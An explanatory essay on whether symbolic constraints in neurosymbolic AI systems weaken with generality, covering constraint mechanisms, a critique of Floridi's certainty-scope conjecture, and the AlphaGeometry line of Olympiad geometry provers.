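# Do symbolic constraints weaken as neurosymbolic systems become more general?

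## What a neurosymbolic system is and what it means for a rule to bind

A neurosymbolic system, or hybrid, is an AI system that combines a trained neural network with a component that manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules, such as a rule engine, a proof checker or a planner. A common claim is that the symbolic component constrains the network strongly only where people can specify the task completely, as in geometry or board games, and that this constraint weakens as the system moves into open-ended work. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, conjectures more generally that the more of unstructured reality a system covers, the less room there is for watertight guarantees about its output, and also states this trade-off as an inequality. Much of the case for using hybrids in high-stakes work rests on such guarantees, so it matters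 whether they hold outside the domains where they are easiest to give.

### The neural part and the symbolic part

A neural network consists of layers of nodes joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs on a large set of examples. The trained network handles photographs, speech and loosely worded requests well, but nobody has written down what it learned. Nicola Jones explains in *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, 2025) that such networks make things up and cannot reliably answer questions beyond their training data. A symbolic component works from statements that a person can read, such as if-then rules, a Python program or a table of legal chess moves, and applies them the same way every time. Its input must also be in symbols, which something else has to supply.

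*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how neurosymbolic systems usually divide the work. The network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into concepts like "red light" or "pedestrian", and symbolic reasoning then draws a conclusion that fits both the concepts and the known rules. This can greatly reduce the training data needed. Jones reports a system by Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognizes objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about their relative positions, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, and Mao's hybrid needed a tenth of that.

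Other hybrids are built differently. The chess program Stockfish pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. A language model can write a short program, pass it to an interpreter and use the result in its answer. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and that Henry Kautz's well-known classification lists six types of integration. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include the Go program AlphaGo, language models that call software tools, and networks with physical laws built into them. When the term is used that broadly, a buyer or regulator can learn very little from the label "neurosymbolic" about whether any rule constrains the network, which depends on where the rule acts.

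### Where a rule can act

A symbolic constraint is an explicit, machine-checkable rule on what the system may output or do. Engineers can add one at several points between the start of training and when the system delivers its finished work.

The earliest is a penalty during training. Training lowers a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A penalty adds a second number that grows as the network puts more probability on rule-breaking outputs. One standard version, the semantic loss, adds up the probability that the network gives to all the outputs that obey the rule and takes the negative logarithm of that sum:

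total loss = task loss + λ × (−log P(rule holds))

The penalty is close to zero when the network gives rule-abiding outputs a probability close to 1, and about 0.69 when that probability is one half. The weight λ sets how much the rule counts relative to accuracy on the task.

A system can also enforce a rule on its output. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduced a layer that fits on top of any neural network and guarantees that its predictions satisfy a given rule. The layer multiplies the probability of every rule-breaking output by zero and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, illustrate this with a driving rule, "(green and clear) implies forward", over three yes-or-no variables. Of the eight possible combinations, the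 rule excludes only the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car is not moving forward. If the network had given that combination a probability of 0.10, the layer would set it to zero and divide the other seven probabilities by 0.90.

A filter on proposed actions leaves the network unchanged and adds a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect. In robotics and driving, this component is called a shield, and it blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal safety rule. Other checkers run later, on finished work. A proof checker accepts or rejects a complete proof, and a test suite does the same for a program, though less conclusively. The timing matters because a system whose proof fails the check can use more computing time to try again, while a car whose next maneuver fails the check is still moving and needs another maneuver immediately.

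### Encouraging compliance and enforcing it

A training penalty differs in kind from the other three. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of the French research agency CNRS, distinguishes encouraging compliance through rewards and penalties from enforcing it with a layer that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects outputs while the system runs.

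In the formula above, the penalty is one term in a sum, so training can trade a somewhat larger penalty for a somewhat better task score. After training, the penalty is no longer used, and nothing checks the network's output on a new input against the rule. The network has learned a tendency to comply, which may or may not carry over to new inputs.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared these approaches on a sudoku task. A network with no rule produced predictions that obeyed the rules of sudoku 11% of the time. A training penalty built from the correct rules raised this to 23%, a gain hardly larger than the spread between repeated runs. With the output layer, the figure was 100%. The penalty did better on a task of predicting people's preferences among kinds of sushi, where it raised compliance from 6% to 88%. The experiments held λ at 1 throughout, so a heavier penalty might have achieved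 more on sudoku, though no weight would guarantee compliance. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar contrast with a different output layer. The chance of violating the constraint was 0% with the layer and roughly 14% to 49% for rival networks without it.

Engineers still use penalties because enforcement has drawbacks. Exact reasoning over all the permitted outputs can require a great deal of computation, and Marra and colleagues point out that the compiled form of a rule may grow exponentially with the rule's length. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, concedes that a hard constraint may draw a sharper line than the problem warrants when a requirement has no clear threshold. It also argues that where compliance is mandatory, an acceptable trade-off does not meet the requirement.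 Finally, it warns against relying on training alone, because a model that satisfies the constraints on its training data may still violate them on new cases.

### Closed domains and open-world tasks

A closed domain is a task whose objects, permitted steps and standard of success are all given in a formal language. Chess is the standard example, because the pieces, legal moves and checkmate all have exact definitions and nothing else can turn up on the board. In an open-world task, relevant objects, events or standards may turn up that no one has formalized. Driving through a town and handling complaints for an airline are both open-world tasks, because drivers can meet situations and passengers can raise problems that no one listed in advance.

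Logic has an older distinction with a similar name but a different meaning. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats whatever it cannot prove from its database as false. If an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, the program concludes that there is none. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasted this with the open-world assumption, under which a program answers only with what it can prove and leaves the rest undecided.

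The closed-world assumption is a convention for drawing conclusions that a programmer can adopt or decline in any task, whereas a closed domain is a kind of task. The assumption often suits closed domains such as chess, where the list of pieces on the board is complete and any unlisted piece is absent. A program for an open-world task can also use the assumption, but it will then treat every hazard missing from its database as nonexistent. Because the terms are so similar, readers may wrongly conclude that symbolic methods belong to closed domains by definition. A table in Floridi's paper lists the closed-world assumption as a feature of symbolic AI and the open-world assumption as one of generative AI, yet Reiter identified the open-world assumption with the usual practice of first-order logic, which is a symbolic method. Whether rules hold in open-world tasks is therefore an empirical question.

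### Four questions about one kitchen

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around a shared house, and the residents tell it never to enter the kitchen while someone is cooking. An engineer turns this instruction into a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The specification says that if a burner is on, the robot may not cross the kitchen doorway. A camera and a neural network detect whether a burner is on, and a controller checks each planned movement against the rule. The residents care about the rule's binding force, which is how reliably it prevents outputs that violate the requirement they intended, rather than the rule as written. The rule can fail to bind in four ways.

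**Coverage** is the share of what matters in a task that the formal rules express. The residents want the robot kept away from hot pans, but their only rule concerns the kitchen doorway. When a resident carries a pot of boiling water out of the kitchen, the robot runs into them in the hallway without breaking the rule.

Such gaps appear when a model writes the rules from a loose description. Bortolotti and colleagues asked language models to turn task descriptions into logical formulas, which is called autoformalization. They gave the models a complete list of each task's variables, which is usually not available in practice. When the descriptions lacked detail, even the strongest model omitted 5 of the 25 variables from its formula for one driving task.

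**Fidelity** is whether a formal rule matches the intended meaning of the informal requirement. Suppose the engineer wrote a rule about cooking that equates cooking with a lit burner. The robot then rolls in while a resident is chopping onions at the counter with every burner off. The boundary between fidelity and coverage is not perfectly sharp, since one could call the onions an uncovered case, but the engineer would fix poor coverage by adding a rule and poor fidelity by correcting an existing one.

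Such slips are easy to make. Bortolotti and colleagues explain their own example, "(green and clear) implies forward", as saying that the car *can* move when the light is green and the road is clear. But the formula requires the car to move, so a driver who waits for a friend at a green light would violate it. If the slip is bad enough, enforcing the formula is worse than having no rule. On a dataset of road scenes, the researchers built a small language model's faulty formula into an output layer that strictly enforced it. None of the resulting predictions satisfied the correct rule, while a comparable network with no rule had satisfied it 65% of the time.

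**Grounding** is whether the symbols the checker receives are true of the world. Suppose the house gets an induction hob. Because the hob shows no flame, the network reports that all burners are off while a pan of oil heats up. The controller applies a sound rule to a false report and lets the robot through.

In a less obvious case from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop for red lights and pedestrians, but its network learns to output the symbol "red light" for both. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The car still stops whenever it should, so tests of its decisions don't reveal the error. But if someone adds a rule that lets the car pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, it can mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on, killing them.

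**Enforcement** is whether the system stops an output that breaks the formal rule. Enforcement fails if the network correctly detects a lit burner and the controller correctly finds that the planned route breaks the rule, but the controller only logs a warning and the robot drives in anyway. It can also fail if the engineer used the rule as a training penalty and installed no controller.

The four questions make the common claim testable. "The rule loses its hold" could describe any of these evenings, but an engineer would respond to each differently. Enforcement concerns only the machine, and an engineer can make the controller cut power to the wheels and prove that it does. The other three questions concern how the rule relates to the residents' wishes and to the actual kitchen, which no proof about the controller can establish. Marra and colleagues make the same point about guarantees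 in general, which extend to what the user intended only if the specification captures that intention and the symbols keep their meaning. Enforcement could therefore stay perfect in open-world tasks while the rule loses binding force in the other three respects.

### Two things called generality

The claim that constraints weaken as systems become more general conflates the range of tasks a system handles with the difficulty of formalizing them. A program that plays a thousand board games handles a broad range of tasks, but each game has complete rules. The delivery robot has one job and one rule, but nobody could list everything that counts as cooking.

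Narrow systems can also have gaps unrelated to a problem's difficulty. Marcus and Ernest Davis observe in *AlphaGeometry2* that a system built for Olympiad geometry cannot express many simple geometry problems that good high school students solve. Its formal language lacks concepts that Olympiad problems never use. Geometry itself can be formalized, and a richer language could express those problems. Everyday life is harder to formalize. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Jones that symbolic rules become less accurate on subjects with many exceptions; for instance, not all people love their children.

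The field's tests seldom separate the two kinds of generality. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen report in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning* that participants in a 2025 research seminar criticized the reliance on synthetic problems, such as adding handwritten digits or solving sudoku, and wanted benchmarks with incomplete sets of rules. Digit sums and sudoku are narrow and fully formal, so success on them is weak evidence about either kind of generality.

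If breadth weakens constraints, a program that learns its thousandth board game should follow the rules of chess less reliably. If the difficulty of formalizing tasks weakens them instead, a system could become very broad and keep its constraints, provided that each new task came with a specification as complete as that of chess. A single-purpose robot could then lose its constraints as soon as it started work in a home, where tasks are hard to formalize.

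## Floridi's conjecture that certainty and scope trade off

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has published the most explicit version of the claim. He defines certainty and scope as numbers and proposes an inequality between them that every AI system of interest should obey. He offers it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute. His tentative view is that it is an "empirical regularity", a pattern that appears in practice but does not follow from a theorem.

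### The two measures and the inequality

Floridi treats an AI system M as a function that takes an input x from a set I and returns an output from a set O. He assumes that each input has a correct answer, Spec(x). Certainty is one minus the error probability on the input where the system does worst:

C(M) = 1 − (highest probability, over all inputs x, that M's output differs from Spec(x))

A system that never errs has a certainty of 1. A system that errs 30% of the time on its hardest input has a certainty of 0.7, however well it does on everything else. Scope stands for the richness of what goes in and what comes out:

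S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) defines as the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record reproduces it. For a set, K is the length of the shortest program that lists its members. Floridi assigns a very low scope to a calculator for single-digit numbers and a very high scope to GPT-4.

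The conjecture is that there is a constant k, between 0 and 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

Another version of the paper uses 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ k, which is equivalent, with a different constant. Floridi draws two corollaries. If a system has a certainty of 1, its scope can be at most k. If its scope exceeds k, its certainty is below 1, and no training or engineering will remove the remaining errors.

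### The results Floridi cites in support

Floridi bases the conjecture on four bodies of earlier work. One concerns the trade-off in logic between expressiveness and tractability, which means that the more a logical language can express, the harder it is to reason in it. With simple yes-or-no variables, reasoning may take exponential time. In first-order logic, which adds statements about "all" and "some", a program can eventually confirm any valid formula but cannot always recognize an invalid one. Greater expressiveness therefore increases computing time, possibly without limit, but it need not cause errors, because a reasoner can stop and answer "don't know".

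Floridi also cites the undecidability of verification. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behavior, so no general checker can decide whether an arbitrary AI system behaves safely. But the theorem applies to checkers that must handle every possible program, and engineers only need to verify the one they are building. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model, but point out that developers can still build provably aligned systems from operations already proven to be aligned.

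In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument from undecidability to systems that change their own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to its code. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates of safety. However, "narrow" here means that the system has stopped changing its behavior. A system that answered questions on every subject but never rewrote itself would count as narrow, so the result has little bearing on breadth. Developers could also permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as giving up some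 generality.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) come nearest to proving a version of Floridi's idea in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate, and a human-level system can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. Suppose someone writes a program G that asks the system, "Does G always halt?" If the system answers yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G halts. An accurate system can therefore never answer yes, so G halts. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this proof, but the system has to abstain.

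The same argument applies to whether a program ever does something harmful. Panigrahy and Sharan note that theirs is a worst-case result and that such a system could still solve a vast number of problems. The result also fits poorly with the common claim about closed domains, because the limit applies even to program verification, which is a fully formal task. Floridi's C is also ambiguous about the distinction between accuracy and trust. He describes a certainty of 1 as a formal guarantee, but under his formula a system that never errs has a certainty of 1 even if nobody has proved that it never errs.

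In one version of machine learning's no-free-lunch theorems, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Floridi infers that generality reduces performance. Goldblum and colleagues object that nearly all of those problems consist of random noise, from which nobody could learn anything, while real datasets share a great deal of structure. They reshaped tables about ad clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for computer vision, and still proved that the networks would do better than chance on new cases. The theorems do show that a learner needs some assumption about the world before data can guarantee anything, but this applies to a single narrow classification problem as much as to a broad system.

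Floridi's remaining support is the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which more complex learners need more examples. Goldblum and colleagues give a simple bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on new inputs ≤ average error in training + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the complexity of the trained model in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a model that compresses to a million bits, a hundred million examples keep the gap between the two errors below about 6 percentage points with 99% confidence. Ten billion examples bring it down to about 0.6. Complexity therefore costs data, and enough data makes up for it. The bound also concerns average error on inputs like those in training, so a model can satisfy it and still fail every time on one particular input. Floridi's C depends entirely on that one input.

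### Problems with the formula

Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, took up Floridi's invitation and disproved the inequality as published. In the version of Kolmogorov complexity that Immediato considers first, every program is at least one bit long, so K(I) and K(O) are each at least 1 and S is at least 2. Any system with a certainty of one half or more therefore has a product of at least 1, which is above k. The single-digit calculator, Floridi's example of a narrow and infallible system, violates the inequality. The first corollary requires a system with a certainty of 1 to have a scope of at most k, but no system has a scope that small.

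Floridi uses the words "sufficiently expressive" to exclude trivial devices with extremely restricted domains, which could exempt the calculator. But the conjecture would still imply that every system it covers has a certainty below one half. Coq, a program that checks proofs its users write, would then need an exemption too, though it is not trivial and is one of Floridi's examples of high certainty and low scope. Exempting every counterexample would make the conjecture true by definition. Immediato argues that a restriction strong enough to preserve the inequality would exclude the systems that motivated it.

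A larger k would not make the conjecture hold either. For the other standard version of Kolmogorov complexity, Immediato constructs a system that reproduces its specification. Such a system could be a table of a million random 100-digit numbers, with a program that returns whichever entry the user asks for. It never errs, so its certainty is 1, and its outputs are so hard to compress that its scope is hundreds of millions of bits. With a long enough table, the scope would exceed any constant. This settles the mathematics, but few people would call a lookup table a broad AI system, so the example does little to weaken the intuition behind the conjecture.

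Floridi's definitions have a more basic problem, which Immediato does not raise. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a set's shortest description, and a huge set can have a very short one. A brief program can list every possible text of up to a million characters, while a list of a thousand random strings, each a thousand bits long, has a complexity of nearly a million bits. By Floridi's measure, a system that accepts only those thousand strings has a far wider input scope than one that accepts any of those texts. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, contains a similar case, in which the set of all strings whose complexity is at most some number needs no longer a description than the number itself.

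GPT-4 accepts any text up to a certain length, so on a literal reading its scope is about as small as the calculator's. Floridi could reply that the input set I should contain only prompts that a person might sensibly write, and that set probably needs a very long description. But K would then reflect how hard it is to specify which prompts are sensible, which is closer to the difficulty of formalizing a task than to its breadth.

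Floridi's measure of certainty, C, also has problems, which Immediato mentions at most in passing. A translation program that handles a billion sentences perfectly but always gets one wrong has a certainty of 0, the same as a program that gets everything wrong. A deterministic program can only score 0 or 1, so the smooth curve that Floridi draws between certainty and scope does not exist for such programs. Reducing the share of inputs that fail from one in a hundred to one in a million does not change C. The definition also requires a Spec(x) for every input, and many open-world tasks have none, such as writing a letter of condolence, which has no single correct text. C is undefined for such tasks, which are the ones the conjecture is supposed to be about.

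Immediato objected in an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), that nobody can use the formula, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a file shows that its complexity is at most a certain size, but nothing can confirm that its complexity is large. Immediato thought this made the conjecture impossible to prove or disprove, but the later refutation needed only the two-bit minimum. The practical objection still holds, since a regulator could not calculate a product's scope. Immediato also objected that the formula leaves out the people and working conditions around a system, which affect its reliability.

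### A proof checker as a counterexample

A simple proof checker, a small relative of the Lean system that many mathematicians use, is a more interesting counterexample than a lookup table. It accepts any string of characters, such as a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the same proof with a gap, or a shopping list, and answers "valid" or "invalid". It checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of rules, and it rejects anything it cannot read as a proof. Checking a finished proof in a simple logic is mechanical and always ends, although no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists.

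The checker accepts any text as input and judges every string correctly, so its certainty is 1. It can do this because "valid proof" has a formal definition, which also rules out text that isn't a proof, such as a shopping list. A yes-or-no answer is a very limited output, but the checker could instead return the theorem that the text proves. Its outputs would then be as varied as mathematics, with no loss of certainty.

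A stronger objection is that the checker answers only one question, however many texts it accepts. But suppose the question were instead whether the text is a sincere apology. The inputs I and the two possible outputs O would stay the same, so S would too. Yet nobody can write down a Spec for sincerity, so correctness can't be guaranteed. The two tasks differ in whether the right answer has a formal definition, and Floridi's S doesn't measure that difference.

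The checker has a certainty of 1 as a mathematical function, but a checker running on a computer can have bugs. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) describes a proof checker that was itself proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. Users must still trust Isabelle, some unverified code that connects the parts, and the software that reads their files. *Metamath Zero* (2019) considers extending such proofs to the machine code and even the logic gates, and notes that a gate-level proof holds only for that chip design. Some trust in hardware therefore remains, but this is also true of a pocket calculator, so it has nothing to do with scope.

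### What remains of the conjecture

Breadth alone does not reduce certainty, as with the program that plays a thousand board games. A hundred verified programs bundled behind one menu still have a certainty of 1, and the bundle loses that guarantee only when an engineer adds a program for a task that cannot be fully formalized, such as judging apologies. Certainty may therefore depend on whether tasks can be formalized rather than on breadth. Floridi's informal wording often comes close to this, as when he says that symbolic systems give proofs on "fully formalised inputs". His conjecture may still hold roughly, because AI systems have mostly become broader by taking in photographs, speech and ordinary prose, which are hard to formalize. He cites Andrew Dickson's argument that safety guarantees are often achievable only in simplified simulations, which fits the formalizability reading better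 than the theorems do.

Floridi corrected the formula once, after Alberto Messina showed him that an earlier published version contained mistakes. Another possible correction is to measure scope by Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the input. This would track breadth better, since a system equally likely to receive any thousand-bit string would have a scope of 1,000. But the proof checker would then combine a certainty of 1 with a very large scope, which would strengthen the counterexample.

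Because Floridi thinks no single component can be both certain and broad, he proposes a small, formally verified core inside a larger envelope of learned components, with fallbacks between them to absorb errors. His example is a self-driving car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The controller is provably correct under known conditions, while the network can cope with real roads but makes some errors.

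This is a neurosymbolic system, and its guarantee covers only the core. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller can follow its rule perfectly and still not brake, which is a failure of grounding. Under Floridi's measure, a single image that the network always misreads with fatal results reduces the whole car's certainty to 0, whether or not it has the core. The core can still prevent other accidents, such as those in which the network detects the pedestrian but the planning software plans to keep driving. How much safety the design adds therefore depends on how many dangerous errors begin outside perception, and Floridi's inequality gives no way to estimate that.

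## Olympiad geometry: AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry combines a strict symbolic engine with a neural network whose suggestions nobody has to trust. Google DeepMind introduced it in January 2024 to prove plane-geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. The task is a closed domain, because points, lines, circles and valid proofs all have exact definitions. Grounding is barely an issue, since each problem defines its own points. Researchers have measured the other three relevant properties, which are coverage, fidelity and enforcement.

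### The loop

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which two components take turns. One of them, the symbolic engine, starts from the problem's premises and derives every fact that follows from them by fixed rules. Some are if-then rules about figures. Others are algebraic, and for these the engine turns statements about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them together. If one equation puts b halfway between a and c, and another puts d there too, the engine derives b = d. It alternates between the two kinds of rule until neither yields anything new, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

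Suppose the problem gives a triangle ABC with AB = AC and asks for a proof that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine runs first and fails to find a proof. A language model then proposes an auxiliary point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again on the larger figure. Now BD = DC, AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The loop stops because the engine has proved the goal; otherwise, the model would have proposed another point. A hard problem from the 2015 Olympiad required three auxiliary points.

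The model learned to propose points without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the engine derive what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it required. This produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. In about 9 million of them, the proof used a point that was not needed to state the theorem. The model learned from these examples when an extra point helps.

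### Why a bad suggestion only wastes time

The network can only add points to the figure, and the symbolic engine derives every step of the proof. A point constructed from existing ones places no new condition on them, so anything the engine then derives about the original points was already true of the original figure. If the network suggests a useless point, the engine derives true but irrelevant facts and wastes some computing time. This holds only if the new point exists, so the system also has to reject constructions such as the intersection of two parallel lines.

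The search depends on being able to try many bad suggestions. At its full setting, AlphaGeometry keeps 512 partial constructions, requests 32 suggestions for each and continues for up to 16 rounds, so one hard problem can use more than 200,000 suggestions. Of 30 Olympiad test problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model.

The suggestions don't have to come from a network. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. It solved 25 of the 30 problems when given random points, and 28 when they favored points with promising properties, such as a place where three lines meet. Better suggestions shorten the search, but the proof's correctness depends only on the engine.

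### A language with nine predicates

The engine can only work on problems written in its own formal language. The first version had nine predicates, or basic types of statement. Seven cover equal segments, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, three points on a line, four points on a circle, equal angles, and equal ratios of lengths. The other two give an angle or a ratio a fixed value.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives the isosceles triangle problem as an example of translation. The premises become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`, which creates the triangle and sets AB = AC. The goal, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, follows a question mark and means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

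Even a translation this short can go wrong. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt and extended the engine as *Newclid*, point out that the original software's ready-made construction for isosceles triangles supplies the equal angles as a premise along with the equal sides. A translator who used it, as seems natural here, would assume the theorem that the engine was supposed to prove. Every step of the resulting proof would be valid, but the translation would not be faithful to the original problem.

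AlphaGeometry2 extended the language in several directions:

- Two predicates ask for the value of an angle or a ratio, so the system can handle "find the angle" problems.
- Three more express linear equations among angles or distances.
- A new notation covers eleven kinds of statement about movement, for example that a point stays on a fixed circle while another point moves.
- Further predicates record facts about the diagram, such as whether two triangles run in the same clockwise direction or whether two differently named points coincide.
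- A problem may now place three or more conditions on a single point. The first version allowed only two, because it built its diagrams one point at a time.

### Coverage as a measured quantity

Chervonyi and colleagues tested both versions on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They split some of the problems to fit the language, which brought the total to 50.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
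|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can express | 33 of 50 (66%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Problems solved | 27 of 50 (54%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Solved, as a share of those expressible | 82% | 95% |

An average gold medalist would solve about 41 of the 50 problems. Much of the improvement came from expanding the language for expressing problems. If AlphaGeometry2 had still solved only 82% of the problems it could express, it would have solved 36, a gain of 9 rather than 15. This assumes the newly expressible problems were no harder than the old ones. Better search, a stronger language model and a far faster engine account for the rest of the gain.

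The coverage figure also depends on which problems count as geometry. Trinh and colleagues reported 75% for the first version but excluded combinatorial geometry, which deals with arrangements of many objects.

The missing 12% consists of six problems. Chervonyi and colleagues write that the language cannot express three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or problems about an arbitrary number of points. One of the six, from 2006, is to prove that one distance is at least as great as another. Another, from 2020, concerns any number n of points that are all at least one unit apart. These problems are as precise as the other 44, and mathematicians can state them formally in a richer language.

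A later system, described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), connects a general language model to an engine based on Newclid and lets the model try up to 200 steps in each attempt at a problem. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, including the two that AlphaGeometry2 could express but not solve. The six it failed on were the six that AlphaGeometry2 could not express. Zhao and colleagues say that these problems largely require calculation beyond the current range of such engines.

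### What each widening cost

Researchers extended these languages by hand. For Newclid, Sicca and colleagues added predicates for lengths and a rule for the Pythagorean theorem, which the original engine could not use even though it solved Olympiad problems. Adding several advanced theorems as rules solved none of the 30 test problems that had been out of reach. Two elementary facts about circles helped more, including the fact that all points on a circle are equally far from its center. With these facts and some auxiliary points chosen by hand, the engine solved a 2008 problem that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Zhao and colleagues added a method for adjusting a whole diagram at once, rules for coinciding points, and textbook results such as Menelaus' theorem.

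These extensions made the system broader, but the engine, not the network, still had to derive each step of the proof. This is evidence against the idea that breadth itself weakens a constraint. The extensions did require expert labor, and each new rule could contain a human mistake.

The engine's record is not perfect. Duan and colleagues report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced proofs is wrong. Sicca and colleagues found rules in the program's code that are missing from its published list. They also examined its proof of a 2009 problem, which uses a point where two circles cross. The circles cross at two points, and the program picked one at random without recording which. With the other point, some of the steps are false. The theorem still holds, but the printed proof omits a condition it needs. Newclid makes such conditions explicit, and AlphaGeometry2 also writes its diagram checks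 into its proofs.

A sound engine cannot prove a true theorem if its language cannot express a premise the theorem needs. One 2021 problem places a point D inside a triangle, but the first version of AlphaGeometry could not express "inside". If D lies outside, every premise the language can express still holds, but the conclusion is false. A proof from those premises would also cover this false case, so a sound engine cannot produce one. AlphaGeometry2 later solved the problem.

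### From English to the engine

The 84% figure is for problems that people had already translated. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried automatic translation with Gemini, Google's general language model. They gave it a few dozen worked examples, asked for five translations of each problem, and had it combine the five into one. This succeeded for 33 of the 44 expressible problems, or 75%.

Without human help, 33 of all 50 problems (66%) reach the engine, which happens to equal the first version's coverage with human translators. The system also needs a numerical diagram, which a separate program produced for 43 of the 44. If the one failure was among the 33 translated problems, the share falls to 64%. The fully automatic system could therefore solve at most 33 of the 50, compared with 42 when people do the translating.

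Newer models translate better, though the evidence is limited. *NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models translated 48 problems into the original AlphaGeometry language. Gemini 3.1 scored highest, at 83% with 54 worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored 75% without examples and 79% with them. The paper excluded problems that took AlphaGeometry too long to run, and it counted a translation as correct if the program accepted and executed it. A translation that turned the problem into a different, easier theorem could pass this test, so the rate of faithful translation may be lower.

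### Geometry solvers in 2026

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding a single point. It competed alongside AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in the general-purpose language Lean, and together they reached the silver-medal standard. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, Lean's library then lacked so many geometric concepts that stating many Olympiad problems in it was impractical. In 2025, the leading AI companies entered the Olympiad with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

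Specialized engines are still improving. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) presents one that solves more problems than either AlphaGeometry's engine or Newclid. But Lean can now handle Olympiad geometry as well. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate a problem into a simple intermediate notation, a fixed program to convert the notation into Lean, and a second language model to build the proof. Lean then checks every step. The system has produced checked proofs for 43 past IMO problems and for the geometry problem of the 2026 Olympiad, which it translated and proved without human repair.

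Translation remains the weak point. Of the 43 automatic translations of past problems, the system proved 29, and people who inspected those translations found them all faithful. It disproved the other 14 by finding counterexamples, which Lean also checked. The original theorems are true, so a false translation must have left something out. In a 2007 problem about a parallelogram, the translation omitted the condition that the corners do not all lie on one line, and the theorem fails when they do. Experts repaired the 14 statements, and the system then proved them all.

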